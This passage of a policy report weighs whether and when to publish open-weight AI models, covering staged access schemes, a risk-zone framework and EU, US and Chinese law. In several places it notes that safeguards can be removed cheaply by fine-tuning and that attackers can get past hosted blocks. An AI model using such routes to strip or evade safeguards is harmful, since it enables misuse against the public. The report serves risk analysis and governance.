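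The practical disagreement may be about how to test models. If testers examine a closed model with its safeguards on and an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, the open-weight model could fail even though both have the same abilities. That difference is reasonable because it reflects what attackers can do with each model. But a test that applies to everyone could therefore still act as a ban on publishing the most capable weights. Tests also measure only what a model can do. To predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it, regulators need to know how fast people install patches and produce vaccines.

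### Does restriction miss its target?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions may move dangerous activity to places where nobody can see it. Most countries lack the computers to train leading models, Gomes writes, so open weights are one of their main routes to AI they control. If they lose that route and get no supervised alternative, some users will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved tools.

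He cites American prosecutors who broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden public AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that a restriction increased the total risk. The staff in the survey were also using public tools, which is quite different from an attacker acquiring a private copy.

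Gomes also points out that closed models can lose their safeguards. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten examples and less than $0.20. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented that. But a closed model's host can inspect the training data, test the altered model and close the account, none of which is possible with a private copy.

His argument is strongest against withdrawing public models. People already have copies, so a ban would mostly affect law-abiding users. The argument is weaker against delaying the release of a new capability, because nobody can download unpublished weights.

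### Using the head start

A third position is that delay is useful only if people use the extra time. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, argues that a release is safe when both the model and the world around it are ready. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes widening access in steps and choosing, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports.

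Defenders would first use the model through a monitored service to find weaknesses. Vetted groups could then fine-tune it on the company's computers, and selected researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Until the weights were released, the company could watch for misuse and withdraw access. The company has a commercial reason to recommend this, since it sells a hosted fine-tuning service.

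Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models before publishing them. Four outside organisations examined Inkling, and staff fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions performed about as well on dangerous tasks as existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that publication would add little risk. That reasoning works for models behind the leaders, but a leading model has no equal to compare it with. The company has not yet specified what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop its release.

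### Three access schemes compared

Developers already stage and vet access in different ways. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for the models that are most capable of hacking.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber | GLM-5.3's staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai |
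| Who gets in | A small group of organisations | Security professionals and organisations | Security partners first, then users of Z.ai's service, then everyone |
| Vetting | Anthropic gives early access to organisations it trusts | Applicants register and OpenAI vets them | Z.ai selects the partners, with no vetting once the weights are public |
| Known results | Reviewers confirmed 1,587 genuine flaws from Anthropic's own scan | Astra completes 92% of exploit tasks for vetted defenders, compared with 2.4% for ordinary users | Z.ai lists 2,436 flaws that its GLM models found |
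| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | Yes | Not after publishing the weights |

These results measure different things and do not show which scheme works best. Anthropic counted the flaws found, not the flaws repaired. OpenAI's percentage shows that vetting removes most of the obstruction defenders face, but not how many attacks those defenders prevented or whether an attacker passed the vetting. Z.ai published its list of flaws on the day it announced the delay, so the list cannot show what partners achieved during that time.

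Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai tried on a test of developing exploits, it trailed only those two. The company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

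Two weeks is long enough to find some faults in a model's safeguards, but too short to repair most vulnerable software. If a partner reported a flaw on the first day and the maintainer took the usual 90 days to fix it, anyone could download GLM-5.3 for 76 days before the patch existed. A delay meant to protect software users should last at least as long as it takes to write and install most patches.

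Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' projects for bugs using a GLM model. This partly answers the objection that vetted access leaves out small defenders, because volunteers can get a list of flaws without receiving the model. Such scanning does not replace a private copy for a company that can't send its data elsewhere, as in Hugging Face's investigation.

### When should a developer publish the weights?

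The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety measures |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone publication |

Tse and colleagues choose a zone by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may therefore be acceptable in a year if defences improve.

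They argue that an open-weight model should cross the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because no host stands between it and an attacker. A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be:

successful attacks = attempts × share not blocked × chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with a closed model, the host blocks 95% of them, and 10% of the remaining 50 succeed. That gives 5 successful attacks. With an open-weight model, nobody blocks the attempts, so keeping the total to 5 would require a success rate of 0.5%, one-twentieth of the 10% for the closed model.

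The gap depends on how well the host's safeguards work against each kind of attacker. If skilled attackers get past half the blocks, the host stops only 47.5% of their attempts, and the acceptable rate is lower by a factor of about 2 rather than 20. The argument for a lower threshold is therefore strongest for dangers from unskilled people, whom hosted safeguards usually stop, and weaker for dangers from states, which may break those safeguards or steal the weights.

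The framework relies on an overall judgement and gives no formula for combining the four factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, also has a commercial interest in publishing weights. People can download a published model almost anywhere, including places where a small hospital may take a year to install patches that a bank in a rich country may install within days. A developer should therefore not assess society's resilience only in the best-prepared countries.

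This reasoning leads to different decisions for the two main dangers. A developer whose model finds many new software flaws has a good case for withholding the weights until defenders have repaired most of those flaws. If a model could substantially help someone cause a pandemic, a few months of delay would achieve little, because no comparable repair would be ready. The developer should keep those weights closed until defences are much better or until it has removed the dangerous ability and shown that others cannot restore it. If a model is far less capable than the leading models in both fields, the benefits of releasing the weights will usually justify the small added risk.

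### Defences that don't depend on the model

Some defences work whether an attacker uses a closed model, a private copy or no AI at all. In software, the priority is to shorten both the time it takes to produce a patch and the time it takes to get it installed. AI can help maintainers confirm reports and draft patches, though people still need to test the patches. Automatic updates reach users who would never install patches by hand, but they should go out in stages because a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. Hugging Face also changed its alerts after the breach so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

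In biology, the purchase of synthetic DNA is a useful checkpoint. Many researchers order it from specialised companies, which can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before filling the order. Tse and colleagues give mandatory checks as an example of stronger biosecurity. Such checks work regardless of which model, if any, helped the customer. Like any other monitor, however, they can miss dangerous orders and flag harmless ones, and if they are voluntary, an attacker can order from a supplier that doesn't take part.

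Companies that host open-weight models such as GLM or DeepSeek can verify customers' identities, watch for attacks and close accounts, much as the original developer would. This could help against the many criminals who use cheap hosted copies. Platforms that distribute models can remove altered versions, but Tse and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

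Computing providers could check the identity of customers who rent many processors and respond to reports of abuse without reading everyone's data. Gomes would go further and have chips prove what kind of work they are doing, under an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Older chips would lack these features, which authorities could also abuse to monitor legitimate users. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated related hardware methods at the scale of a leading model. None of these checks would cover a small model running on a home computer.

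### What the law requires

The European Union has the most specific rules. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this. According to Tse and colleagues, the developer's duties for such a model include safety evaluations, adversarial tests, reports of serious incidents and protection against cyberattacks, even if the model has an open licence. The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the law. These rules require developers to assess the risk before they publish a model, but they do not forbid open weights as such.

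These rules are much less effective at reaching people who alter a model. Someone who modifies a model significantly becomes responsible as a provider, but removing safeguards takes very little computing. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one 60-millionth of the threshold for systemic risk. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, although other laws may still apply to the finished product or to harm done with it.

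*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the United States had no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models in July 2025. President Biden's 2023 order had introduced reporting requirements for leading developers, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Axios reports that by August 2026 the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. SiliconANGLE reports that the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have restricted their dealings with companies without a licence.

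China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangerous abilities that emerge in advanced models. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has since recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on shared safety rules, inform users of the risks and state which uses they prohibit.

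Written prohibitions are hard to enforce once people have a model's weights. Meta's licence banned military use of its models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. They also point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because developers have no common standard. A country that requires tests before publication can bind developers under its jurisdiction, but its residents may still be able to download a similar model published elsewhere.
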